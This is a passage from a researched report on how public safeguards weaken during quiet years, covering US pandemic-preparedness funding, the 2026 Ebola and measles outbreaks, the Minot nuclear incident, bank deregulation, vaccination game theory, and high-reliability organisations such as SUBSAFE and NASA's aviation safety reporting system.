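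CDC's regular budget changed much less. It stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, through Ebola and Zika. After the COVID-19 outbreak, it rose by 9% in 2022 and 11% in 2023, and Congress has held it almost level since, at $9.2 billion in 2026. That is about 21% more than in 2021 before inflation, but consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2021 and 2025 and have kept rising, so the budget has roughly the same buying power as in 2021.

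Emergency money is a poor substitute for a regular budget because a health department cannot use it to promise anyone a career. Trust for America's Health makes this argument in asking Congress for $1 billion a year in preparedness grants. The group lobbies for this funding, but its argument is sound, and it will be tested on a large scale when a $5 billion CDC grant ends on 30 November 2027. CDC set up the grant after covid-19 to help 107 health departments hire staff and modernise their data systems, and most of the money came from a single emergency law.

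Some surges left ratchets, which are changes that stay in place after the attention has gone. In 2006, during the bird flu scare, Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which created a senior federal official for health emergencies. In 2018, after HHS had been unable to use federal disaster relief money against swine flu, Ebola or Zika, Congress created a reserve fund that CDC can draw on as soon as an infectious disease emergency looks imminent.

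Congress has put $875 million into the reserve fund, including $600 million from emergency laws in 2020. In March 2026 the fund still had $541 million to spend. An older reserve, the Public Health Emergency Fund, has had no new money for many years. According to the Congressional Research Service, its balance is $56,508.

Funding therefore does not collapse after a scare. The 2026 budget has $1.1 billion for developing drugs and vaccines against health emergencies, $1 billion for the national stockpile and $850 million for Project BioShield, which promises companies a buyer for medicines that have no ordinary market. Together these are more than five times HHS's whole biodefence budget in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. The categories don't match exactly, but the mismatch is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

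Funding has gradually shrunk for state and local health departments and hospitals, whose staff would probably see the first patients. Downs expected something like this. He thought agencies would continue after the public lost interest, but with less money than the job requires.

### Cutting preparedness on purpose

Forgetting does not explain the cuts that the Trump administration has proposed since 2025. Its budget request for 2026 would have cut CDC's funding by about half. For 2027, CDC's budget table shows the health department grants falling from $735 million to $350 million, about a fifth of their 2002 level in real terms. The 2027 request would also abolish the hospital programme and move its work into the health department grants, according to AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026).

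The White House called the hospital programme wasteful and argued that ending it would let states and cities "properly" fund their own plans, according to Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025). Republican-led and Democratic-led states replied that they could not easily replace the money. The principle that states should pay for their own preparedness is respectable but fits epidemics badly, because a state that catches an outbreak early also protects its neighbours and has no reason to count that benefit when it sets its budget.

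The administration proposed increases as well as cuts. Its 2027 request adds $94 million for emerging and animal-borne infections and $50 million for immunisation and respiratory diseases. It largely keeps the funding for hospitals that specialise in diseases like Ebola, according to the *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office. The officials who made these choices have thought about the subject and disagree with their predecessors.

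Congress refused most of the 2026 cuts. In *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again* (October 2026), the physician Jeremy Faust reported that Congress was clearly going to refuse again, and quoted a former HHS budget official who said of the new proposal that "no one cares". In 2025 CDC was nervous enough to hold back some job advertisements and calls for grant applications until the budget passed. In 2026 it published them as usual, including an advertisement for the director of a centre that the 2027 request would close. The friction that Baumgartner and Jones describe has protected existing precautions in this case, although it often delays new ones.

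That protection has limits, because a government can weaken an agency without cutting its budget. Between late 2024 and May 2026, CDC lost about 3,600 staff, roughly 28% of its workforce, while its funding stayed flat, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). In March 2025 HHS also announced it would take back about $11.4 billion in covid-era grants, but courts blocked this in the states that sued.

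McKillop and colleagues point out that the largest part of the covid grant money, about $8.9 billion, belonged to a programme that also supported everyday disease surveillance and laboratory work. Ending covid grants once the emergency has passed is not complacent in itself, but the need for this everyday work had not fallen. The United States had 2,285 confirmed measles cases in 2025, the most since 1991, mainly in communities with low vaccination rates.

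Congress has since tried to limit what the administration can do alone. The 2026 budget law sets funding amounts for individual CDC programmes, which earlier laws left to non-binding guidance. It also requires HHS to publish a plan 60 days before moving any CDC programme elsewhere in the department, and to give Congress three days' notice before cancelling a grant.

What might prevent a cut depends on whether it comes from neglect or from rejection. A reminder of the last disaster won't persuade officials who remember covid-19 mainly as a time when governments overreacted, and it may even harden their view. They need evidence that a particular programme works, which HHS has failed to collect.

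### Treaties, funds and a watchdog

International preparedness has followed a similar course, though some of the institutions have been shorter-lived. Aid for preparedness rose during covid-19, and in 2022 governments set up the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, to help poorer countries pay for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. (This is a different fund from the one whose shrinking support Jim Yong Kim complained about in 2017.) Then several large donors cut their aid budgets. By May 2026 development assistance was falling to levels last seen in 2009, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026).

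The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank created that board in 2018, after the West African Ebola epidemic, to monitor whether the world was ready for the next one. Its mandate ends in 2026. In its last report, the board concluded that the world is no safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago. It noted, for example, that mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poorer countries affected, compared with 17 months for covid-19 vaccines. The board wants governments to replace it with a permanent monitor. The timing supports its case, since it is closing during a very large Ebola epidemic, although any outgoing watchdog might make the same recommendation.

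The main international response to covid-19 is the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot ratify it yet because they have not agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

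African governments and the European Union have proposed rival versions of the PABS Annex. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) explains that both would rely on binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. They differ on who should hold the samples and data, on what terms others may use them, and on when a company should have to start sharing the benefits. In May 2026 governments extended their deadline by a year. In November they repeated their promise to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

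Calling this neglect would be unfair, because negotiators met repeatedly in June and July alone, and they are disputing who gets vaccines first, which mattered a great deal in 2021. But slow negotiations are risky, because Kingdon's policy window may close before they finish. A negotiator of the original agreement made much the same point in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

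### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease from the Bundibugyo virus, with eight confirmed cases. By 2 December there had been 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The epidemic has slowed only slightly, with about 65 new confirmed cases a day in November, compared with about 71 a day over the previous six weeks. Health workers were following up 79–84% of patients' contacts each week, below their target of 95%, and fighting in the affected areas was getting worse.

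Funding for the DRC's Ebola outbreak came after cases had appeared. In mid-July, WHO still had less than half of what it needed, according to CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026). By late September, donors had promised over $2.9 billion, according to a briefing by Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, reported in Cullinan's *Almost $3 Billion Raised For DRC’s Ebola Outbreak* (2026). That is about four years of the US CDC's preparedness grants to American health departments. The United States was the largest donor, having provided $887 million and pledged another $267 million.

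Donors had reportedly paid out a little over $900 million of their pledges by 20 November, less than a third of the September total, according to Africa CDC figures in allAfrica's *L'ONG NRC demande «une approche plus globale et inclusive» dans la riposte* (2026). In *Ebola en RDC* (2026), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained of a persistent gap between the hundreds of millions raised and what patients and front-line staff were getting. Some of this delay is hard to avoid, because teams have to find staff, vehicles and safe roads in a war zone. They can do that much faster if someone has paid to keep them ready beforehand.

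Nearly everything on the American list of new spending is for fighting this epidemic: treatment units, burial teams, protective equipment and contact tracing. The list also includes wider disease surveillance, which could be useful for years if funding continues after the epidemic. So far in 2026, emergency funding has risen sharply, but there is little sign that any of the increase will last.

It may be too early to expect new preparedness funding after the latest outbreak. After the West African epidemic, Congress passed its emergency law in December 2014 but did not create the reserve fund until 2018. The administration published its 2027 budget request before the latest outbreak, so the request can't show whether the outbreak changed funding. Congress's final 2027 budget and donors' actions once the case count falls will be better evidence.

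### Are the risk and the bill overstated?

REPPARE, a research project at the University of Leeds, disputes the evidence behind this section's assumption that more preparedness would be worth having. In *Rational Policy Over Panic* (2024), its researchers examined the documents that WHO, the World Bank and the G20 group of large economies had used to argue that pandemic risk is growing quickly. They concluded that the evidence cited did not support the claim.

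The REPPARE researchers argue that reported outbreaks have become more common partly because laboratories can now identify infections that doctors would once have missed. They also argue that deaths from outbreaks were falling in the years before covid-19, which they treat as an outlier, and that spending on preparedness may divert money from diseases that kill people every year, such as malaria and tuberculosis. A companion report questioned the estimate by WHO and the World Bank that preparedness would cost about $31 billion a year. The researchers do not deny that pandemics happen or that some preparation is sensible.

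A rising count of outbreaks is weak evidence of rising danger if people are also looking harder for them. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board says that outbreaks are becoming more frequent, but anyone who relies on that claim needs to correct for better testing.

The argument from falling deaths is much weaker. Suppose that a pandemic killing ten million people has a 2% chance of happening each year. It would kill 200,000 people a year on average, yet two decades without one would still be more likely than not. We should therefore usually expect to see falling deaths over a decade or two, even if the danger is large and constant. Treating covid-19 as an outlier removes the kind of event that preparedness is for from the data. Preparedness is worth its cost if the risk is high enough, whether or not the risk is rising.

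REPPARE's criticism is strongest on cost. The organisations that estimate how much preparedness the world needs are often the ones that would spend the money. In July 2026 the American agencies responsible for emergency drugs and vaccines put their own shortfall at $66.9 billion through 2031, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026). That is about $13 billion a year on top of existing spending. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, three times the average in the example above, and bed nets are a proven way to save some of them. New preparedness spending on that scale should have to do more good than the same money spent on bed nets.

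The Ebola pledges can be read as a case against costly panics or as a case for spending earlier. They come to about $230,000 for each confirmed case, far more than donors spend on a malaria patient. Part of that money protects people who would otherwise catch the disease, so the cost per case overstates the price of the benefit. Still, the pledges illustrate how expensive it is to start late, and REPPARE's objection to costly panics is compatible with spending steadily on a few cheap things, such as laboratories and trained staff.

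The criticism is much weaker when applied to the programmes that have been shrinking. CDC's preparedness grants, at $735 million, cost a little over $2 per American per year. Even if another pandemic were several times less likely than the board believes, it would be hard to argue that the grants were halved in response to the evidence.

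## How did safeguards weaken in nuclear weapons handling, bank regulation and vaccination?

The American pandemic grants shrank publicly, through successive budgets. Other safeguards in the United States weakened in different ways. The Air Force's handling of nuclear weapons declined because the people responsible for it lost status, bank regulation weakened because the industry kept lobbying after voters had lost interest, and measles vaccination fell because each family does better by leaving it to others. Years without a disaster contributed to all three declines, but they explain the Air Force's much better than the other two.

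### The flight from Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Its crew thought the missiles were unarmed, and nobody discovered the mistake until a ground crew at Barksdale began unloading them, about 36 hours after airmen at Minot had taken them out of storage.

Minot's staff once used orange cones and several placards to mark which missiles were nuclear. By 2007 the only marker was a sheet of paper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. Four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off, but they did not follow the procedure.

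If four independent checks each missed one error in ten, only one error in 10,000 would get past all four. But people in an organisation where standards are slipping are likely to skip their checks at the same time, especially if each group assumes that another has looked.

The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) found that the service had paid less attention to its nuclear mission since 1991 and was losing expertise, but judged its nuclear safety and security to be "sound". Seven months later, an outside task force led by James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, was much harsher. Its *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008) described an "unambiguous, dramatic, and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission. By then, the Pentagon had also discovered that it had mistakenly shipped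 parts of nuclear missiles to Taiwan in 2006.

Much of that decline came from changes in military careers. After the Cold War the Air Force was busy with conventional wars in the Gulf, the Balkans and Afghanistan, and it lowered the rank of the jobs that dealt with nuclear weapons every day. Officers who started out on nuclear missiles could expect to spend the rest of their careers in space operations, so few built up long nuclear experience. Nuclear training almost disappeared. No single command was responsible for the nuclear forces, so nobody senior had the job of requesting money for them.

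Inspections might have caught the decline, but they weakened too. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Defense Science Board (2007) inquiry into Minot, told a congressional committee that inspectors had gradually examined less, until their inspections no longer showed that a unit was ready (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*).

After 1991, nuclear war was much less likely, so the United States could reasonably keep fewer weapons and take its bombers off alert. But mislaying a warhead was as dangerous as it had been in 1985, so there was no reason to guard each one less carefully. The Schlesinger task force blamed "both inattention and conscious budget decisions", which seems right. Nuclear work looked unimportant when little was happening, and wars elsewhere offered ambitious officers more attractive assignments.

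The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticizes the task force for moving from fixing problems to promoting nuclear weapons. The task force had also been asked to bolster international understanding of the American deterrent, which encouraged this shift. The criticism is fair, because an airman can doubt that nuclear deterrence is useful and still count warheads correctly. It does much less to weaken the findings about rank, training and inspections, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of deterrence.

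### Bank rules after the 2008 crash

Bank regulators face an industry that gains from looser rules and has the money to keep lobbying for them, whereas nobody lobbied the Air Force to handle its warheads less carefully.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the rise and decline of financial regulation the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), he argues that a crash gives some politician the chance to pass a reform that the industry would normally block. Regulators then implement it with growing hesitation and enforce it weakly, and eventually legislators cut it back. By then the public has lost interest, while each bank still has a great deal at stake. Even investors may side with the banks, because limits on systemic risk (the danger that one failure will spread through the financial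 system) can reduce lending and employment.

What Coffee adds to Downs's issue-attention cycle is an opponent who doesn't get bored.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was the main American response to the 2008 crash. Among other things, it put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, including stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Coffee predicted in 2012 that the act would be weakened over time. Coffee (2018) reported that almost all changes to American regulation since 2012 had loosened it, and that the stress tests, possibly the most useful part of the act, were among the rules relaxed. In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how strictly to treat most of the banks in between.

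The timing is better explained by organised opposition than by forgetting. Coffee dates the turn against regulation to 2012, less than four years after the crash, when many Americans were still out of work because of it. By comparison, flood insurance purchases took about nine years to fall back after a flood. Coffee also saw no similar reversal in Europe, which had been through the same crisis. The bank rescues may also have helped the industry politically by preventing a worse collapse that would have kept voters angry for longer.

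Looser rules may have contributed to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had about $210 billion in assets, well above the old threshold for stricter regulation but below the new one, and its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed.

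The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Michael Barr, led a review of the Fed's own role in the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The first three findings were that the bank's managers failed to manage its risks, that supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable it was, and that supervisors did too little about the problems they found (Federal Reserve Board, 2023). The fourth was that a change in the Fed's approach had lowered standards and made supervision less effective. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, called the review's conclusions about supervisors its most interesting and most nebulous. According to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review said that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

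Others think the loosening mattered less, or not at all. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who investigated separately, did not blame a softer supervisory culture, and blamed the relaxed rules only for the period when the bank had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed* argues that the review should have blamed inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises. Those rises explain the timing of the failure, but they hit every American bank and most survived, so they can't explain why this one failed. Silicon Valley Bank is therefore good evidence that rules loosen as Coffee predicted, but only moderate evidence that the loosening caused a disaster.

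The rules may also have needed loosening. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, the Yale law professor Roberta Romano traces the act's high costs to its political origins. Legislators who write a law during a crisis know little about what caused it, so some later cuts will inevitably correct mistakes. Even Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. He was hardly neutral by 2018, since he had joined the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. But even if $50 billion was too low, $250 billion may still have been too high, and the lobbying makes it hard to tell how much of the change was a correction.

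### Why vaccination invites complacency

Vaccination can decline without a lobby or a neglectful institution, because a successful vaccine removes each family's own reason to use it.

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, worked out what would happen if vaccination were voluntary and parents considered only the risk to their own child. They defined r as the risk that parents see in the vaccine, divided by the risk they see in the disease if their child catches it. If r is 0.01, parents think the disease is a hundred times as dangerous as the vaccine. Parents vaccinate if an unvaccinated child's chance of eventually catching the disease is greater than r. As more of them do so, the disease becomes rarer and that chance falls, so coverage stops rising when the chance equals r.

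How quickly π falls depends on R₀, the number of people whom one patient would infect if nobody were immune. In a standard model of an epidemic, with a vaccine that always works,

π = 1 − 1/(R₀(1 − p))

Setting π equal to r gives the coverage at which parents settle:

p = 1 − 1/(R₀(1 − r))

A disease dies out only if vaccination coverage reaches 1 − 1/R₀. For measles, R₀ is roughly 15, so the threshold is 93.33%. If parents think the vaccine is a hundredth as dangerous as measles, they stop at 93.27%. If they think it is half as dangerous, they stop at 86.7%, and if they think it is almost as dangerous, nobody vaccinates. Purely self-interested parents who see any risk in the vaccine never quite eliminate the disease, because the last few can rely on everyone else being vaccinated.

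Real parents imitate each other as well as weighing risks. Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, added this to the game. If x is the share of parents who vaccinate, L is the number of reported cases and ω is the perceived risk of the vaccine relative to the disease, coverage changes at the rate

κx(1 − x)(L − ω)

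where κ sets how fast opinions spread. Coverage rises when cases are high enough to outweigh worry about the vaccine, and falls when they are not. The x(1 − x) makes the change slow when nearly everyone agrees, since parents then rarely meet anyone who has chosen differently.

Bauch and Bhattacharyya tested the model on two vaccine scares in England and Wales, one over the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s and the other over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine from 1998. In each, coverage took four or five years to reach its lowest point, and imitation helps to explain why the fall took that long. Models with both imitation and a response to disease usually fitted the data better than models without them. The exception was a model that had neither but let perceived risk follow a very flexible curve. It did about as well or better in some tests. For whooping cough, the full model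 could predict very little until the first large outbreak in 1978, and then predicted the next ten years fairly well.

Both scares began with alarming claims in the news, and the researchers entered the rise in perceived risk into the model as an input. Their results therefore support the idea that parents are easier to frighten about a vaccine when the disease is rare, but don't show that rarity alone can start a decline in vaccination.

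### The return of measles

American history suggests that eliminating a disease isn't enough to make vaccination rates fall. The United States eliminated measles in 2000, meaning that the virus no longer spread continuously within the country. In the 2019–20 school year, 95.2% of kindergartners still had their MMR doses. School vaccination requirements no doubt helped, since vaccination was never purely voluntary for most parents.

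Coverage then fell to 92.4% by 2025–26, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026). The share of children without full coverage rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%. Only 11 states remain above 95%, the usual target for stopping measles from spreading. Medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so the whole rise in exemptions comes from parents with religious or personal objections.

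By 3 December 2026 the United States had confirmed 6,943 measles cases for the year, the most since 1991 and three times CDC's current count of 2,289 for 2025. Hospitals had admitted 775 of these patients, and about 97% of cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). CDC counts 12 deaths, while state health departments count at least 15, according to Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026). On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's elimination status because one strain had spread there continuously for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

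Before the vaccine, measles killed an estimated 400–500 Americans a year and put 48,000 in hospital, according to CDC (2026). Few parents of young children remember that, which probably makes claims about the vaccine's dangers more persuasive. Covid-19 and the distrust that followed it better explain why coverage fell when it did, since few parents remembered the toll of measles in 2019 either. *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025) argues more generally that prior beliefs and social influence shape vaccination decisions, and that parents are not perfectly rational judges of risk.

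### What happened when the danger came back

If a safeguard weakened mainly because of quiet years, it should recover when the danger returns. In the Air Force it largely did, at first. The government dismissed the service's top military and civilian leaders, as Arms Control Today (2008) notes, and by September 2008 the Air Force was tracking more than 180 corrective actions. Within three and a half years there were so many inspections that the Defense Science Board recommended fewer, according to Hans Kristensen in *Defense Science Board*. In 2013 the board called the nuclear forces "thoroughly professional, disciplined, committed to the mission", Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line* reports.

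In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on a monthly proficiency test. Investigators soon implicated more than 90 of them. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force's civilian head, concluded that officers had cheated because they felt they needed 100%. The officers were under more scrutiny than their predecessors had been before Minot, so the cheating was not a simple relapse into neglect. Much of the renewed attention had gone into scores and inspections, which were easier to fix than the job's low prestige.

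Banks had a reason to resist new rules even after a failure. In April 2023 Barr said the Federal Reserve would revisit its requirements for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023). He proposed that the largest banks hold considerably more capital, a cushion against losses. After a long industry campaign, he agreed in September 2024 to cut the proposed increase by about half.

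Neighbouring states responded to measles in opposite ways. During New Mexico's 99-case outbreak in 2025, uptake of the MMR vaccine rose by 55%, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year’s outbreak* (2026), much as the game would predict. Texas's legislature had not forgotten measles when it passed a law making school vaccine exemptions easier to get, because the state had more than half of the country's reported cases at the time, according to Dayton Daily News' *National childhood vaccination rates fall again as exemptions set another record*. Nationally, exemptions rose from 3.6% of kindergartners to 4.2% in 2025–26, while measles was spreading and the Trump administration was changing federal vaccine policy, according to Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026).

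However, the kindergarten figures lag behind parents' current views. A child who started school in autumn 2025 was due a first dose in about 2021, when covid-19 was also disrupting appointments. Exemption figures are more up to date, but the latest cover a school year that ended before most of this year's cases. The country had confirmed only 2,465 cases by 6 August. The 2026–27 figures will be a better test of whether a large outbreak can bring distrustful parents back to vaccination.

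## How do some organisations stay alert when almost nothing goes wrong?

An American aircraft carrier replaces almost its entire crew every forty months. Half its officers leave each year, and many of the sailors who launch and land its jets are about twenty. Yet carriers have few disasters, so their caution must outlast the people who learned it. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) tried to explain this record in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*.

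The three researchers also studied air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid. Organisations like these, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents, became known as high-reliability organisations.

### On the flight deck

A jet landing on an aircraft carrier catches a cable on the deck, and machinery below has to brake the cable with the right force for the jet's weight. For each landing, separate teams in different compartments set four of these machines by hand, while as many as a dozen people around the ship listen in. By April 1987 there had been 250,000 such landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, requiring about a million settings, with no record of an aircraft lost to a setting error. The risk of such a loss was probably below three in a million per setting, by the rule of three. Experienced crew members thought there had been six or seven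 serious setting errors across the whole fleet in twenty years.

At Minot, four groups skipped their checks on the same missiles. Checks on an aircraft carrier are harder to skip because many people hear the same exchange as it happens and respond as soon as something departs from the routine. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flights if something looks dangerous, and is not punished for being wrong.

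Rochlin and colleagues think high turnover helps. They describe the aircraft carrier as one huge school, in which almost everyone is both learning a job and teaching one. New officers question old procedures, and long-serving petty officers have to defend them. The researchers see more danger in stable, routine work, which lets people relax. But the training takes time. When one carrier cut its preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a difficult exercise, at visibly greater risk.

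Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five habits, in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

- Preoccupation with failure means treating a small error as a possible symptom of something larger. A crew that catches a wrong setting in time still asks how it happened.
- Reluctance to simplify means not filing a problem under a familiar label too soon, as NASA did when it called foam strikes "in-family".
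- Sensitivity to operations means that somebody always knows what is happening in the work itself, as the people listening to the landing crews do.
- Commitment to resilience means preparing to recover from errors as well as to prevent them. Most carrier officers can do several jobs besides their own, so they can take over in an emergency.
- Deference to expertise means that in a crisis the decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The night before the *Challenger* launch, the opposite happened.

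These habits plausibly make organisations safer, but the evidence for this is weaker than their popularity suggests. The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that they also studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole. The habits can also disappear quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese training ship and killed nine people, after crew members had failed to question their captain's actions. A patient-safety newsletter, APSF (2003), judged that the crew had gone from high reliability to low within hours.

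### Submarines after *Thresher*

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies more on paperwork than on habits. It began after USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board.

*Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul the shipyard tested 145 of them, on condition that the tests didn't delay the submarine, and 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were bad. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the Navy thinks a joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt water shorted the electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the system that should have emptied the ballast tanks. Nobody knows the exact cause. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, volunteers who sued the Navy for the inquiry's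 testimony connect the loss to an increase in operating depth.

A little arithmetic explains why the Navy decided to check everything. Suppose that one failed joint can sink a submarine, and that each of 3,000 joints has a 0.1% chance of failing on a deep dive, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

That falls below 1% only if each joint's chance of failing is below about one in 300,000, which no inspector can judge by looking at a sample of joints.

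SUBSAFE therefore requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence for all work on the hull and on the systems that keep water out or bring the submarine back to the surface. The evidence is a set of records, such as weld forms and pressure tests, signed by the person who did the work. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If one is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however good it was. Anyone who later opens up a certified system has to create new records and restore the system to its certified condition.

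Three separate offices have to agree before a submarine goes to sea. One manages the submarine's cost and schedule, another sets the technical requirements, and a third audits the work. Each can stop the certification until its objection is resolved, so the manager with a deadline can't waive a rule alone, the way Mulloy waived the shuttle's launch constraint. Auditors inspect each submarine after construction and after major overhauls, and they periodically inspect the shipyards, the fleet and headquarters.

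Every year, SUBSAFE staff also watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to two minutes of sound from a submarine's hull collapsing, while the trainer reminds them that people were dying as it happened.

The U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, and the Navy says no certified submarine has ever sunk.

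The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because the earlier losses include primitive submarines and wartime accidents. Between 1945 and the loss of *Thresher* in 1963, the Navy lost only two submarines. At that rate it would have lost about seven since then. With seven losses expected, the chance of one or none was under 1%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Better designs and a smaller fleet after the Cold War must also have helped, though nobody can say by how much.

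SUBSAFE still became complacent. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of the whole programme, and over the next few years auditors and a group of senior engineers found that people had begun to treat its standards as goals rather than requirements. Sullivan blamed "complacency fostered by past success". There had been audits throughout the 21 years since *Thresher*, but it took an examination of the safety programme itself to expose the problem. The loss of *Challenger* in 1986 added to the pressure to act on it. The Navy also made the safety office independent only in 1985, so part of the design that people now admire was added later to fix a weakness.

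### Learning from other people's near misses

In October 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that airlines had no way to pass such warnings to one another.

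The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then paid for a confidential reporting system but asked NASA to run it. Pilots were unlikely to trust a system run by the agency that could take away their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has since received more than 2.3 million reports.

The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a mistake the pilot reports within ten days, provided that the mistake was not deliberate and the FAA has not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. It can still record a violation. Crimes and accidents get no protection, so the offer mostly covers near misses and small errors. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. They may telephone the pilot with questions before returning the part of the form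 that has the pilot's name on it, and they eventually destroy the original.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts alert whoever can fix it. They have sent about one alert for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so the system depends on airports, airlines and the FAA taking its alerts seriously.

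The great advantage of this system for managing rare disasters is that it collects many reports of small failures. A pilot may fly for an entire career without a crash, but NASA now receives about 10,000 reports a month. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because it rises when pilots become more willing to report, and *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as valid statistics. NASA says that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Railways and hospitals have copied the design, and it is an obvious model for AI incident reporting.

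### Nuclear plants that insure each other

American nuclear companies have a financial reason to watch each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the owners take this liability seriously, according to the blogger Jack Devanney, and that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant.

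INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other plants, who know where operators cut corners. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that a single mutual company, owned by the utilities, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, which puts it in a strong position to insist on membership. A bad inspection can therefore have consequences for a plant's managers well before any accident, even when the public has long forgotten Three Mile Island.

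INPO keeps its findings confidential, so it is hard to judge how well this works. Devanney strongly criticises the government's own inspectors, so his praise of INPO deserves somewhat less weight. The United States has had no meltdown at a commercial plant since 1979, but it has come close to a serious accident. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The leaking had gone on for years despite peer inspections and insurance.

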